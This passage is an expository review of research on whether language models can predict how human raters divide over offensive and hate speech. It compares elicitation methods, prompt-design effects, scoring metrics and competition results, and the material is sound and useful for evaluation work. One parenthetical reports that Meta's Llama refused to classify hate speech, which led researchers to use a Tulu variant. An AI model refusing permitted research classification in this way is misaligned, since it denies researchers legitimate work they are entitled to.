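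They then tested five models on survey questions about politics and social values, and on ratings of how likely people were to read certain books. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats or women, and some also included examples of how that group had answered similar questions. The table gives three of the models' average distance from the group's real answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the maximum.

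| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized distribution | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| Sequence of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 |

The unadjusted token probabilities were less accurate than giving every answer the same probability, which would have had an error of 0.363. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error but barely changed Llama's. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*. Some of this gap is sampling error, since 30 draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115. The verbalized answers were not especially accurate either. On the two datasets where people also guessed how each group had answered, their error was 0.250 and GPT-4's was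 0.204.

Hu and colleagues found the same ranking in SimBench, which includes the DICES safety ratings. Verbalized distributions beat token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they tested, and the token probabilities were often much further from the human answers than an even split would be. Base models did reasonably well with token probabilities. They therefore used token probabilities for base models and verbalized distributions for instruction-tuned ones. This gives each type of model a suitable method, but a difference in scores between the two types could then come from the method as well as the training.

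Newer models show the same gap outside harmful content. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared model predictions with human choices in economic games and personality surveys. In single-round games, Claude Opus 5's sampled choices were 26.7 points from the human distribution on a 100-point scale, and its verbalized distribution was 8.9 points away. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the distances were 24.9 and 6.5 points. Raising the temperature is unlikely to close gaps of this size. In the study of travel choices, sampling gave almost the same answer every time at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.0, and the divergence between the sampled and verbalized distributions fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

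### When sampling does better

The clearest contrary result concerns abusive and offensive language. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 101 items from each of three datasets: tweets about Brexit, conversations with chatbots, and the MD-Agreement tweets. They asked the model for a yes or no ten times at temperatures of about 0, 0.8 and 2, and also asked it to state a distribution directly. The sampled replies matched the raters more closely than the stated distributions did on all three datasets. On MD-Agreement, their distance from the raters was between 0.22 and 0.26, compared with 0.36 for the stated distributions. Token probabilities did about as well as sampling.

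Pavlovic and Poesio attribute most of sampling's advantage to items on which all raters agreed. On those items, the sampled replies were nearly unanimous, while the stated distributions put too much weight on the label no rater chose. The scores do not show that sampling captured the raters' disagreements. Given how often the MD-Agreement raters split, a predictor that always put 100% on the correct majority label would have a distance of about 0.17, better than any of the methods. A constant 50/50 prediction would score about 0.33, slightly better than GPT-3.5's stated distributions.

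The effect of temperature is also consistent with a method that flattens every item's label distribution alike. On MD-Agreement, where raters were unanimous on only 42% of items, raising the temperature from near 0 to 2 reduced the distance from 0.26 to 0.22. On the chatbot conversations, where raters were unanimous on 86% of items, the same change increased the distance from 0.08 to 0.10.

Several of the settings in which sampling won on distance in the experiments of Ni and colleagues also involved randomly chosen Gab posts, many of which get little or no disagreement. The clearest case was an 8-billion-parameter model used without reasoning or examples, which missed by 0.158 with sampling and by 0.290 with stated percentages. Sampling also gave it the higher variance correlation, 0.357 against 0.283, so agreement on easy posts may not be the whole explanation. (The model was a variant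 of Llama called Tulu, because Meta's own version refused to classify hate speech.)

Training can also reverse the ranking. Huang and colleagues found that models trained on records of human behavior tended to do better when sampled than when asked to state the distribution. In single-round games, the error of one such model, Centaur-70B, was 16.9 points when sampled and 32.3 when asked to state the distribution. It had learned to imitate individual choices, which is what sampling requires.

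Asking the model to state percentages is the better default for a current general-purpose model and posts that divide people. A dataset of mostly clear cases can favor sampling, so a fair test would report results for unanimous and contested posts separately.

### How the prompt changes the answer

All three methods depend on a prompt, and equally reasonable prompts can give different results. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs. The designs used the same definitions but varied whether the model labelled the two categories together or separately and in which order, whether it was given one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, at a temperature of 1.

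The three runs of one model under one design typically agreed at 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's agreement with itself fell to 0.76 when the design changed, and agreement with the human majority was 0.54. Repeating a single prompt therefore produced very little variation, even at a temperature of 1, and did not show how much the labels would change under another design.

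The proportion of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. Showing six tweets at once lowered the proportion labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. The same change raised the proportion labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction would work for all of them. Reiter and colleagues call this variation *instrument uncertainty* because it comes from the measuring tool and not from the tweets.

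Task design also affects people's labels, but less than it affects models' labels in this comparison. Across the human versions of the task, the proportion labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 4.6 for the models in designs that did not ask for confidence. For hate speech, the standard deviations were 2.7 and 5.1. The human and model designs were not identical, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Asking about both categories together lowered the proportion that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' proportion by 2.7. Even a prompt that copies the raters' instructions exactly may therefore affect a model differently from how the instructions affected the raters.

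A model's stated confidence also depends on the prompt, and asking for it can change the labels. Asking for a confidence score raised the proportion of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points, and showing tweets in groups of six lowered the average stated confidence by 6.6 points. The scores also matched the model's own consistency much better than they matched its agreement with people. For offensive language, stated confidence differed by about 22 points on average from the rate at which the model's labels agreed with an individual rater's, but by only 5 or 6 points from the rate at which they agreed with its own labels under another prompt design.

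Reiter and colleagues did not ask for vote shares and kept the wording fixed, so their figures do not show how much a stated 60/40 split would change under a different prompt. They recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same items, and more when the exact level matters. For vote shares, researchers could ask the model what percentage of people would call a post offensive and, separately, what percentage would not. If the two answers do not add up to about 100, the stated split depends partly on which label the prompt names.

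## How the match between model and crowd is scored

Researchers score how well the model's distribution agrees with the raters' vote shares. Papers use about half a dozen scores. Some are the same quantity under different names, and others can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

In the invented example below, five raters judged each of five posts, and a model predicted the percentage of raters who would answer "offensive". Post 3 is the car-park post. The model is fairly close on four posts but far off on post 4. Lower is better in the last three columns.

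| Post | Raters' share | Model's share | Raters' spread | Model's spread | Distance | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 100% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.052 |
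| Average | 52% | 46% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.085 |

### Distance between vote shares

The simplest score is |p − q|, the gap between the raters' share p and the model's share q, averaged over posts. Here it is 0.22, so the model's percentages are off by 22 points on average.

For any number of labels, the usual generalization is the *total variation distance*, which adds up the gaps on all the labels and halves the sum:

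TV = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Half the sum of the gaps across all labels is the fraction of votes that would have to switch labels to turn one distribution into the other. With two labels, the gap on "not offensive" always equals the gap on "offensive", so the sum counts the same gap twice, and halving it gives |p − q| again.

Several scores in current papers are therefore identical for two-label tasks. Ni and colleagues use the gap between model and crowd in one label's share and call it DistAlign. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses half the sum of the gaps for both labels and calls it the mean absolute error. Pavlovic and Poesio report the total variation distance as DistCE. All three scores would be 0.60 on post 4 and 0.22 overall.

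Other papers omit the factor of one half. The Manhattan distance in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) is the full sum, so the same model would score 0.44. A reader who compared that with another paper's 0.22 would wrongly conclude that one model was twice as accurate as the other. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, use a score where higher is better. Their *soft accuracy* takes the smaller of the model's and the crowd's shares for each label and adds these up, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance, or 0.78 here. It can be read as the proportion of votes that the model predicted correctly. They also tested which scores agree with people's preferences between predictions. A soft score based on this kind of overlap did best, though the correlation was modest.

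Plain distance can favor an overconfident model when panels are small. Suppose 90% of a population would call a post offensive. Five raters drawn from it will all say "offensive" 59% of the time. Over many such posts, a model that answers 100% will be 0.10 away from the recorded share on average, while a model that gives the true 90% will be 0.118 away. With the squared error, (p − q)², the accurate model scores better, at 0.018 against 0.028. Squaring also gives large misses much more weight. In the worked example, post 4 accounts for 55% of the total distance but 84% of the total squared error. The soft Brier score in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization* adds the squared errors for all labels, so with two labels it is twice (p − q)².

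### Cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence

*Cross-entropy* penalizes a model for giving little probability to labels that raters chose. With two labels and natural logarithms, it is

CE = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The score's lowest possible value is the *entropy* of the votes, a measure of spread that is 0 only when everyone agrees. On the car-park post the minimum is 0.67, so the model's score of 0.70 is nearly perfect. Its score on post 2 is lower, at 0.59, but further above that post's minimum of 0.50. Average scores for different datasets are not comparable either, because a dataset with more disagreement has a higher minimum.

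Cross-entropy is infinite if the model gives 0% to a label that any rater chose. Software avoids this by replacing the zero with a tiny number, but the score then depends on which number is used. This severe penalty makes sense if ignoring a minority view is the worst error a model can make, but it also means a few overconfident answers can outweigh hundreds of good ones.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* stays finite. It compares the entropy H of the average of the two distributions, m, with the average of their entropies:

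JSD = H(m) − ½ × [H(p) + H(q)]

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It penalizes errors near certainty more than errors of the same size near an even split. The model misses post 1 by 10 points and post 2 by 20, but the divergence is higher on post 1 (0.052 against 0.035) because the model gave some weight to a label that nobody chose, while on post 2 it only got the size of an existing minority wrong.

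Published figures for this score may not be directly comparable. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reports the score's square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, and also abbreviates it to JSD. The model's score on post 4 could be given as 0.28 with base-2 logarithms, 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.53 as the square root of the base-2 figure.

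These formulas also serve as training targets. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) compares cross-entropy, Jensen-Shannon divergence and squared error as targets for classifiers of hateful posts.

### Finding the posts that divide people

A moderation team may care less about exact percentages than about which posts will divide people. *Variance correlation* measures how well the model predicts this. It is the Pearson correlation, across posts, between the raters' spread p(1 − p) and the model's spread q(1 − q). In the worked example it is 0.88, which is high even though the model puts post 4 on the wrong side.

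The score is high because shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance. A model that reversed every rater share in the table would get the majority label wrong on all five posts and still have a variance correlation of 1. Pavlovic and Poesio also report an entropy error, the gap between the model's entropy and the raters', which would be 0 for the reversed model. Lu, Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by correlating the shares themselves. That correlation is 0.65 on the five posts and would be −1 for the reversed model.

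Neither kind of correlation detects a constant error. Suppose the raters' shares on five posts are 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, and a model's answer is 30 points too low for each. The variance correlation is 0.98, even though every answer is badly wrong and the model's 0% for the first post implies that the raters all agreed.

Distance and variance correlation can also favor different models. In an example from Ni and colleagues, the raters' shares on two posts are 0.33 and 0.40. One model predicts 0.40 and 0.33, so it misses each share by 0.07 and gets the order wrong. The other predicts 0.15 and 0.40, so its average miss is larger (0.09) but it gets the order right. Distance favors the first model, which would be more useful to a researcher estimating how many people object to each post. Variance correlation favors the second, which would be more useful to an editor choosing which posts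 to review.

Variance correlation needs a mix of posts that raters agree on and posts they dispute. If the minority on every post is between a third and a half of the raters, the variance of their ratings can only range from 0.22 to 0.25, and much of the difference between posts is due to chance. Ni and colleagues therefore calculate the correlation only on randomly chosen items and use distance for the contested ones.

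### Graded scales

In some datasets, raters grade how offensive or sarcastic a text is on a scale. Total variation distance ignores the order of the grades. In the earlier sarcasm example, half the raters answered 1, a quarter answered 2 and a quarter answered 3. Suppose two models predict the same split, except that one puts the last quarter at 4 and the other puts it at 6. Both have a total variation distance of 0.25, although the second prediction is much further from the raters' answers.

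The *Wasserstein distance* counts how far the votes would have to move. If P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of raters and of the model's probability at or below grade k, it is

W = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

The first model moves a quarter of the votes by one grade, for a distance of 0.25, and the second moves them by three grades, for a distance of 0.75. The maximum distance is 5 on a scale from 1 to 6 and 10 on a scale from −5 to 5, so raw scores from different scales are not comparable. The formula also treats every step as equal, but for harm, the step from "not offensive" to "slightly offensive" may matter more than any later one.

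### Comparing scores with simple guesses

It is hard to interpret a distance of 0.22 without knowing what a model could score using no information about how people disagree. The next table applies five simple rules to the same posts. Variance correlation is undefined for any rule that gives every post the same spread.

| Prediction | Majority labels right | Distance | Cross-entropy | Variance correlation |
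|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 4 of 5 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Always 50/50 | none (ties) | 0.34 | 0.69 | undefined |
| Always the dataset average, 52/48 | 3 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.69 | undefined |
| Right majority label at 100% | 5 of 5 | 0.16 | infinite | undefined |
| Right majority label at 80% | 5 of 5 | 0.12 | 0.44 | undefined |
| Raters' shares reversed | 0 of 5 | 0.68 | infinite | 1.00 |

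The model beats both constant guesses. But a rule that gives the majority label 80% confidence on every post beats the model on distance and cross-entropy, even though it doesn't distinguish divisive posts from others. No real system can use this rule, because it requires the raters' answers, but it shows how much of a good score can come from predicting the majority.

A fairer test keeps the model's predicted labels but gives each the same confidence. With that confidence set to 80%, the example model's distance would be 0.24 instead of 0.22, so varying its confidence improves its score very little. Researchers should choose the fixed confidence using separate posts, since tuning it on the test posts would make the comparison too hard on the model.

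The best constant guess depends on the dataset. Always answering 50/50 does well on contested posts, and always answering the dataset average does well when nearly every post is harmless. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, give a realistic example of a model that hedges. They trained a classifier to predict whether readers would find an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion in tweets about vaccination and immigration. Five people had judged each tweet. The classifier's average prediction stayed between 0.50 and 0.62 for tweets with two, three, four and five "yes" votes. To expose this hedging, they compare the average prediction on unanimous "yes" tweets with the average on unanimous "no" tweets. The difference is 0 for any constant guess and 0.8 for the model in the worked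 example. They also check calibration against the votes, so tweets with a prediction of 0.6 should get about three "yes" votes out of five. This check catches a model that always answers 0.5 on a lopsided dataset, but a model that always answers the dataset average would pass.

SimBench, the collection of 20 datasets on human behavior, builds a simple guess into its score. Hu and colleagues compare a model's total variation distance from the human answers with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability:

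S = 100 × (1 − model's distance / uniform guess's distance)

A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Hu and colleagues divide the model's distance by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. For the five posts that average is 0.34, which gives the example model a score of 35. If they divided by the uniform guess's distance on each post instead, a model that answered 100/0 on the car-park post would score −300, because the uniform guess misses by only 0.1 there, and an evenly split post would require dividing by zero.

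Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 45 models tested, scored 40.8, meaning its error was about 40% lower than that of a uniform guess. Ten models scored below 0. A positive score is weak evidence that a model captures disagreement, because a uniform guess is easy to beat wherever people mostly agree. On the five posts, a model that assigned 100% to the correct majority label each time would score 53, even though it predicts no disagreement.

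### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

The choice of score has shaped a series of public competitions called Learning with Disagreements, or LeWiDi. Teams train a system on posts with the individual raters' votes, then submit predictions for new posts. The first edition, in 2021, included language and image tasks, and only the humor task was subjective. It attracted very few entries.

The 2023 edition is the most relevant to harmful content. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, describe its four datasets, all of which offered a choice between two labels:

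| Dataset | What raters judged | Items with full agreement | Best cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | hate speech in 1,120 English tweets | 69% | 0.235 |
| ArMIS | sexism in 943 Arabic tweets | 65% | 0.469 |
| ConvAbuse | abuse in about 4,000 conversations with chatbots | 86% | 0.185 |
| MD-Agreement | offensiveness of 10,753 English tweets | 42% | 0.472 |

About 30 teams submitted predictions, and the organizers ranked them by cross-entropy against the soft labels. Because HS-Brexit and ConvAbuse contain less disagreement, the lower scores there don't show that systems predicted it better. On MD-Agreement, the lowest possible cross-entropy is about 0.33 if the test tweets divided raters as often as the full collection did. A system that always gave the correct majority label 83% confidence, the average level of agreement, would score about 0.46. That is slightly better than the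 winning score of 0.472, but the winners also had to predict the majority label.

The organizers' only baseline assigned 100% probability to the most common label in each dataset. Cross-entropy penalizes this so heavily that the baseline was easy to beat (it scored 7.385 on MD-Agreement). A constant 50/50 prediction would have scored 0.693 on every dataset, and 8 of the 25 teams did worse than that on HS-Brexit.

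The cross-entropy ranking separated systems that had almost the same F1, the measure of success on the majority label. On MD-Agreement, two teams had F1 scores of 80.9 and 81.0 but cross-entropies of 0.729 and 0.508. The team with the cross-entropy of 0.729 had not used the raters' disagreement in training.

Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) also calculated F1 for the 14 best submissions separately on items with high, medium and low agreement. It fell sharply as agreement fell. On items where each label had between 40% and 60% of the votes, the systems' labels were wrong 46% of the time, only slightly better than chance. This result concerns the majority label, so it does not show that the systems' vote shares were worst on divided items. Small panels also often get the majority wrong on such items. If the population splits 60/40 and a panel splits three to two, the panel's majority differs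 from the population's 40% of the time. Even a perfect predictor of the population's view would therefore have an error rate close to the systems' 46%.

None of these scores measures whether a model can predict which raters will see hate. In HS-Brexit, three of the six raters were Muslim immigrants in the UK and three were a control group. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the Muslim raters saw hate and the control group did not. A model that predicted a 50/50 split for those tweets would get a perfect score, even though its prediction wouldn't show which group saw hate.

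The 2025 edition replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for graded ones, after an assessment found that cross-entropy behaved counterintuitively. Leonardelli and colleagues (2025) also added a second contest, in which teams predicted each rater's answers. They introduced a better baseline too, which gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data. For irony, the best entry had a Manhattan distance of 0.422 and the baseline 0.518. Halving these gives total variation distances of 0.21 and 0.26. Two teams in the irony task did worse than the baseline.

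Raters for the 2025 datasets judged sarcasm, irony, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one statement follows from another, but not harm. Sarcasm and irony cause some of the disagreement over offensive posts, but even within the competition, success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another. The team that came first on both paraphrase and inference was fifth on both sarcasm and irony. The 2025 rankings are therefore weak evidence of which systems would best predict a split over hate speech.

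## How far untrained models are from the crowd

The most basic test, called *zero-shot*, gives a language model a post, a definition of harm and a question, without training it on raters' votes or showing it labelled examples. Lu and colleagues ran this test on every tweet in MD-Agreement with 12 models, most of them released in 2024. Six came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and six were open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mixtral families. The prompt defined offensive language and told the model to reply only "yes" or "no".

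To measure confidence, they asked each model the same question at five temperatures (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and averaged the answers. A model that answered "yes" three times out of five got a score of 0.6, which can be compared directly with the vote share of five raters. The error is the squared difference between the model's score and the raters' vote share, averaged over tweets. They left out OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users cannot change.

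The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall error. The last two columns, calculated from the vote counts, show what two simple strategies would have scored.

| Raters' votes | Tweets | GPT-4o's accuracy | GPT-4o's squared error | Same accuracy, always certain | Always 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five to zero | 4,535 | 94.0% | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.250 |
| Four to one | 3,156 | 80.7% | 0.127 | 0.156 | 0.090 |
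| Three to two | 3,062 | 59.9% | 0.193 | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| All tweets | 10,753 | 80.4% | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.135 |

On a three-to-two tweet, a model that gives the same answer five times misses the raters' share by 0.4 if it agrees with the majority and by 0.6 if it does not. With GPT-4o's accuracy, the average squared error would be

0.599 × 0.4² + 0.401 × 0.6² = 0.240.

On the three-to-two tweets, a model that always answered 50/50 would miss by only 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01. GPT-4o's error of 0.193 is much closer to the certain model's 0.240. It is slightly lower because GPT-4o's answer changed with the temperature on some tweets. A change on about a quarter of the three-to-two tweets would explain the difference.

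The models also agreed with themselves more often than closely divided raters agreed with each other. Across the five temperatures, the models' self-agreement stayed above 0.75 even on tweets that split the raters three to two, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, a score of 0.75 would mean that two runs of a model gave the same answer 87.5% of the time. Two raters picked at random from a three-to-two panel agree only 40% of the time.

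Over the whole dataset, only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had a lower squared error than a constant 50/50 answer. None of the 11 models beat a constant answer of 34%, the average vote share for "offensive", which would have had an error of 0.109. However, GPT-4o's answers distinguished between tweets, which a constant answer cannot do, and had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the vote shares. Most of its excess error came from answers that were too extreme. If the Pearson correlation was about as high as the rank correlation, rescaling its answers so that 0% became about 17% and 100% became about 65% would have cut its error to roughly 0.06. A perfect predictor would have an error of about 0.03, the noise floor for this dataset.

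### What the falling scores measure

All 12 models were much less accurate on tweets that split the five annotators three to two (54% to 60%) than on unanimous ones (79% to 94%). Always answering "not offensive" would have been right on 55% of the split tweets. Lu and colleagues take these results as a sign that the models cannot resolve subjective cases. But on such tweets the majority of five annotators often differs from the majority of the population, so even a perfect predictor of the population's view would not be much more accurate.

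The rank correlation between GPT-4o's answers and the votes also fell, from 0.81 on unanimous tweets to 0.63 on four-to-one votes and 0.23 on three-to-two votes. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that models do not recognize uncertainty. But the vote share takes only two values within each group. On three-to-two tweets these are 0.4 and 0.6, so the correlation measures only whether the model answers "yes" more often when three raters did than when two did. A model that correctly answered 50/50 on every close vote would have no measurable correlation. The squared errors are better evidence of overconfidence.

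Agreement would also drop on divisive texts if a person took the model's place. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows this pattern for 13 models on general text-coding tasks, where three people had labelled each text. The study sets aside each person in turn and compares the models with that person. In the seven sets of texts that people had coded more reliably, average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The study concludes that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from the text or the coding instructions, not from errors peculiar to the models.

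### GPT-4o as a sixth rater

The published accuracy and F1 scores together determine the numbers of false alarms and missed cases, and therefore how often each model flagged tweets at each level of disagreement. The next table gives the calculated rates for GPT-4o and for Gemini 1.5, one of the models that flagged the most.

| Raters who said "offensive" | Tweets | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Gemini 1.5 |
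|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 3,669 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 2,043 | 19% | 53% |
| 2 of 5 | 1,673 | 39% | 77% |
| 3 of 5 | 1,389 | 59% | 91% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |
| 5 of 5 | 866 | 91% | 99% |

GPT-4o's flags closely followed the raters' votes. It flagged 39% of the tweets that 40% of raters found offensive, and 59% of those that 60% found offensive. A rater picked at random from each panel would have flagged almost the same percentages. But GPT-4o rarely changed its answer to any one tweet. Given 100 tweets like the car-park post, it would flag about 59 and pass about 41, and it would repeat most of those decisions if asked again. In this test it behaved like one additional rater, so its answers to a single tweet usually did not show how the raters were divided.

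A platform could therefore use GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers to get a good estimate of how much offensive material it hosts. An editor could not use them to find posts that divide people, because GPT-4o would usually answer "yes" both for a post that everyone finds offensive and for one that three in five people find offensive.

Most of the other models called too many tweets offensive. Lu and colleagues measured the models' accuracy at 45.77% on tweets that two of five raters had called offensive, so the models called more than half of these tweets offensive when most raters had not. In one example, two of five raters objected to a tweet that spelled America as "Amerikkka", but GPT-4o and Llama 3 called it offensive all five times. The prompt may have contributed, because it listed profanity and vulgar expressions as types of offensive language, whereas the raters' instructions covered vulgar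 wording used to insult someone. A model that applied the list literally would flag swearing aimed at nobody. But the prompt's wording cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o received the same prompt and its rate of offensive labels matched the raters' votes.

The models also disagreed with each other. On tweets that split annotators three to two, the agreement between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 was only 0.28, although each model was consistent with itself. Part of this disagreement reflects Gemini's lower threshold for flagging, since it flagged about 83% of these tweets and GPT-4o flagged 48%.

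Lu and colleagues also report that the models did badly on sarcasm and well on swearing, but F1 is easier to raise when more of the tweets are offensive. On tweets that had divided the raters, the average F1 of four models was 54.6% for sarcastic tweets and 83.8% for tweets with swearing. The majority of raters had called 50 of the 162 sarcastic tweets offensive, and 415 of the 588 tweets with swearing. Labelling every tweet offensive would have scored 47.2% on sarcasm and 82.8% on swearing, so the models improved on that rule by about seven points and one point respectively.

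Smaller models can fall well short of a single rater. Piot, Otero and colleagues (*Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, 2025) tested three compact models on three hate speech datasets, using only posts with exactly three human raters. They measured agreement on the same scale, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Dataset | One person and the other two raters | Mistral Nemo and the human majority | Llama 3.1 8B and the human majority | DeepSeek R1 (8B) and the human majority |
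|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETESTS (Spanish) | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| HateXplain | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Two of the three models barely did better than chance, so there is little point in asking whether their confidence matches the crowd's division. The test was hard because the prompt didn't define hate speech and the models had to answer with a single word, although DeepSeek R1 was built to reason in writing first. Piot and colleagues also used a measure of agreement that allows for disagreement within each group, and the models still diverged from the people. Yet the models' labels ranked hate speech classifiers in much the same order as human labels did. As with GPT-4o's total number of flags, a result over a whole dataset can look good even when the individual answers don't match the raters' answers.

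### Uncertainty in the token probabilities

Yes-or-no answers may hide some of a model's uncertainty. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 70% on one tweet and 99% on another will usually answer "yes" to both. Lai and colleagues therefore looked at token probabilities. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. Each model graded posts from four datasets: 627 tweets for hate speech, 2,094 YouTube comments for unacceptability, the cross-cultural comments for offensiveness, and Measuring Hate Speech for violence.

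The study found that the models' uncertainty rose as the raters disagreed more. It also found that when a model chose a grade that no rater had chosen, which the study calls a *ghost prediction*, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. If both findings hold, the models' uncertainty gives some indication of which posts are divisive, but their confidence may be most misleading when their grades are furthest from the crowd's.

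The measure of uncertainty makes both findings hard to interpret. For each rater, it compares the model's probabilities with the grade that rater chose. If there are K grades and the rater chose grade y, the score is

(1/K) × [(1 − p(y))² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all other grades].

Suppose there are five grades and a model puts 100% probability on one of them. The score is 0 for a rater who chose the same grade and 0.4 for a rater who chose another. If all the raters agree with the model, the average is 0. If 40% of them choose a different grade, the average is 0.16. The score rises with human disagreement even though the model is completely certain in both cases. The study also subtracts a term for the model's own grade, but this does not remove the problem.

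On ghost predictions, every rater chose a different grade from the model, so a completely certain model always scores 0.4. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the five grades scores 0.16. A lower score here is therefore a sign of hedging, but the study treats higher scores as a sign of uncertainty. If the larger models had lower scores on ghost predictions, they may have been less confident in these grades, not more, and the probabilities they gave each grade would show whether they were.

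The variation in ghost scores from post to post provides better evidence. In the cross-cultural comments, the scores fell as disagreement among the raters rose, which suggests that the models were less confident on posts that divided people. The YouTube comments showed a similar pattern. The correlation was weaker for the hate speech tweets and consistently weak for the violence grades. Any information these models' probabilities contain about human disagreement does not carry over reliably from one dataset to another.

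The number of ghost predictions is also a poor measure of how far a model is from people, because it depends on the number of raters. About 32 people judged each cross-cultural comment and together used 92% of the available grades on average, so a grade chosen at random would match no rater only 8% of the time. In the violence data, about six people judged each post and often all chose the same grade, so a random grade would match no rater 65% of the time. Lai and colleagues found the fewest ghost predictions in the cross-cultural comments, as we would expect from this difference alone.

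### Chatbot safety and the average rating

Large panels give a more precise target. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared five models with 112 raters who had each judged all 350 conversations in DICES-350. The models rated how unsafe the chatbot's last reply was from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as "unsafe" (2 or more for GPT-3.5). The paper then correlated each model's ratings with the share of raters who had called each reply unsafe.

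GPT-4's ratings had the highest correlation with the average human rating, 0.59, when it analysed each conversation in writing first. The median human rater's correlation was 0.51, and GPT-4 did better than about 81% of the raters. Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.58 without any written analysis. Using GPT-4's full ratings from 1 to 5 raised its correlation only to 0.61.

The panel as a whole was much more consistent than any individual rater. The average of three randomly chosen raters correlated at 0.72 with the whole panel's average, and the averages of two random halves of the panel correlated at 0.95 with each other. The panel's average is therefore very stable, so noise in the votes cannot explain most of GPT-4's shortfall.

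These figures fit a simple model in which each vote is an independent random draw. If one rater's correlation with the average is r, the correlation for the average of k raters should be

√(k × r² / (1 + (k − 1) × r²)).

With r = 0.51 and k = 3, this gives 0.72, the figure Movva and colleagues found. A correlation of 0.59 gives k = 1.5. By this measure, GPT-4's judgment was equivalent to about one and a half raters, similar to GPT-4o on MD-Agreement, where it performed like one extra rater.

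A model can correlate well with the crowd's average rating without matching the crowd's spread. After the researchers reduced GPT-4's ratings to "safe" or "unsafe", its spread was 0 on every conversation, but its correlation with the average was still 0.59. An individual rater's votes have no spread either, so comparing GPT-4 with the median rater tests whether it is a good single judge.

A model's correlation with raters can be a poor guide to how well it matches their spread. As an invented example, suppose four replies are called unsafe by 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of raters. The table compares two models with a baseline that gives the same answer for every reply.

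| Model's answers | Correlation with the raters' shares | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Always 50% | undefined | 0.20 |

The first model has a high correlation, but it never predicts disagreement and is further from the raters than the constant answer is. The second has a perfect correlation, but it predicts a near-even split on all four replies, including those on which 80% of raters agree. Stretching or squeezing all of a model's answers by the same rule leaves the correlation unchanged, as a constant error does, although it can turn predictions of near-unanimous agreement into predictions of near-even splits.

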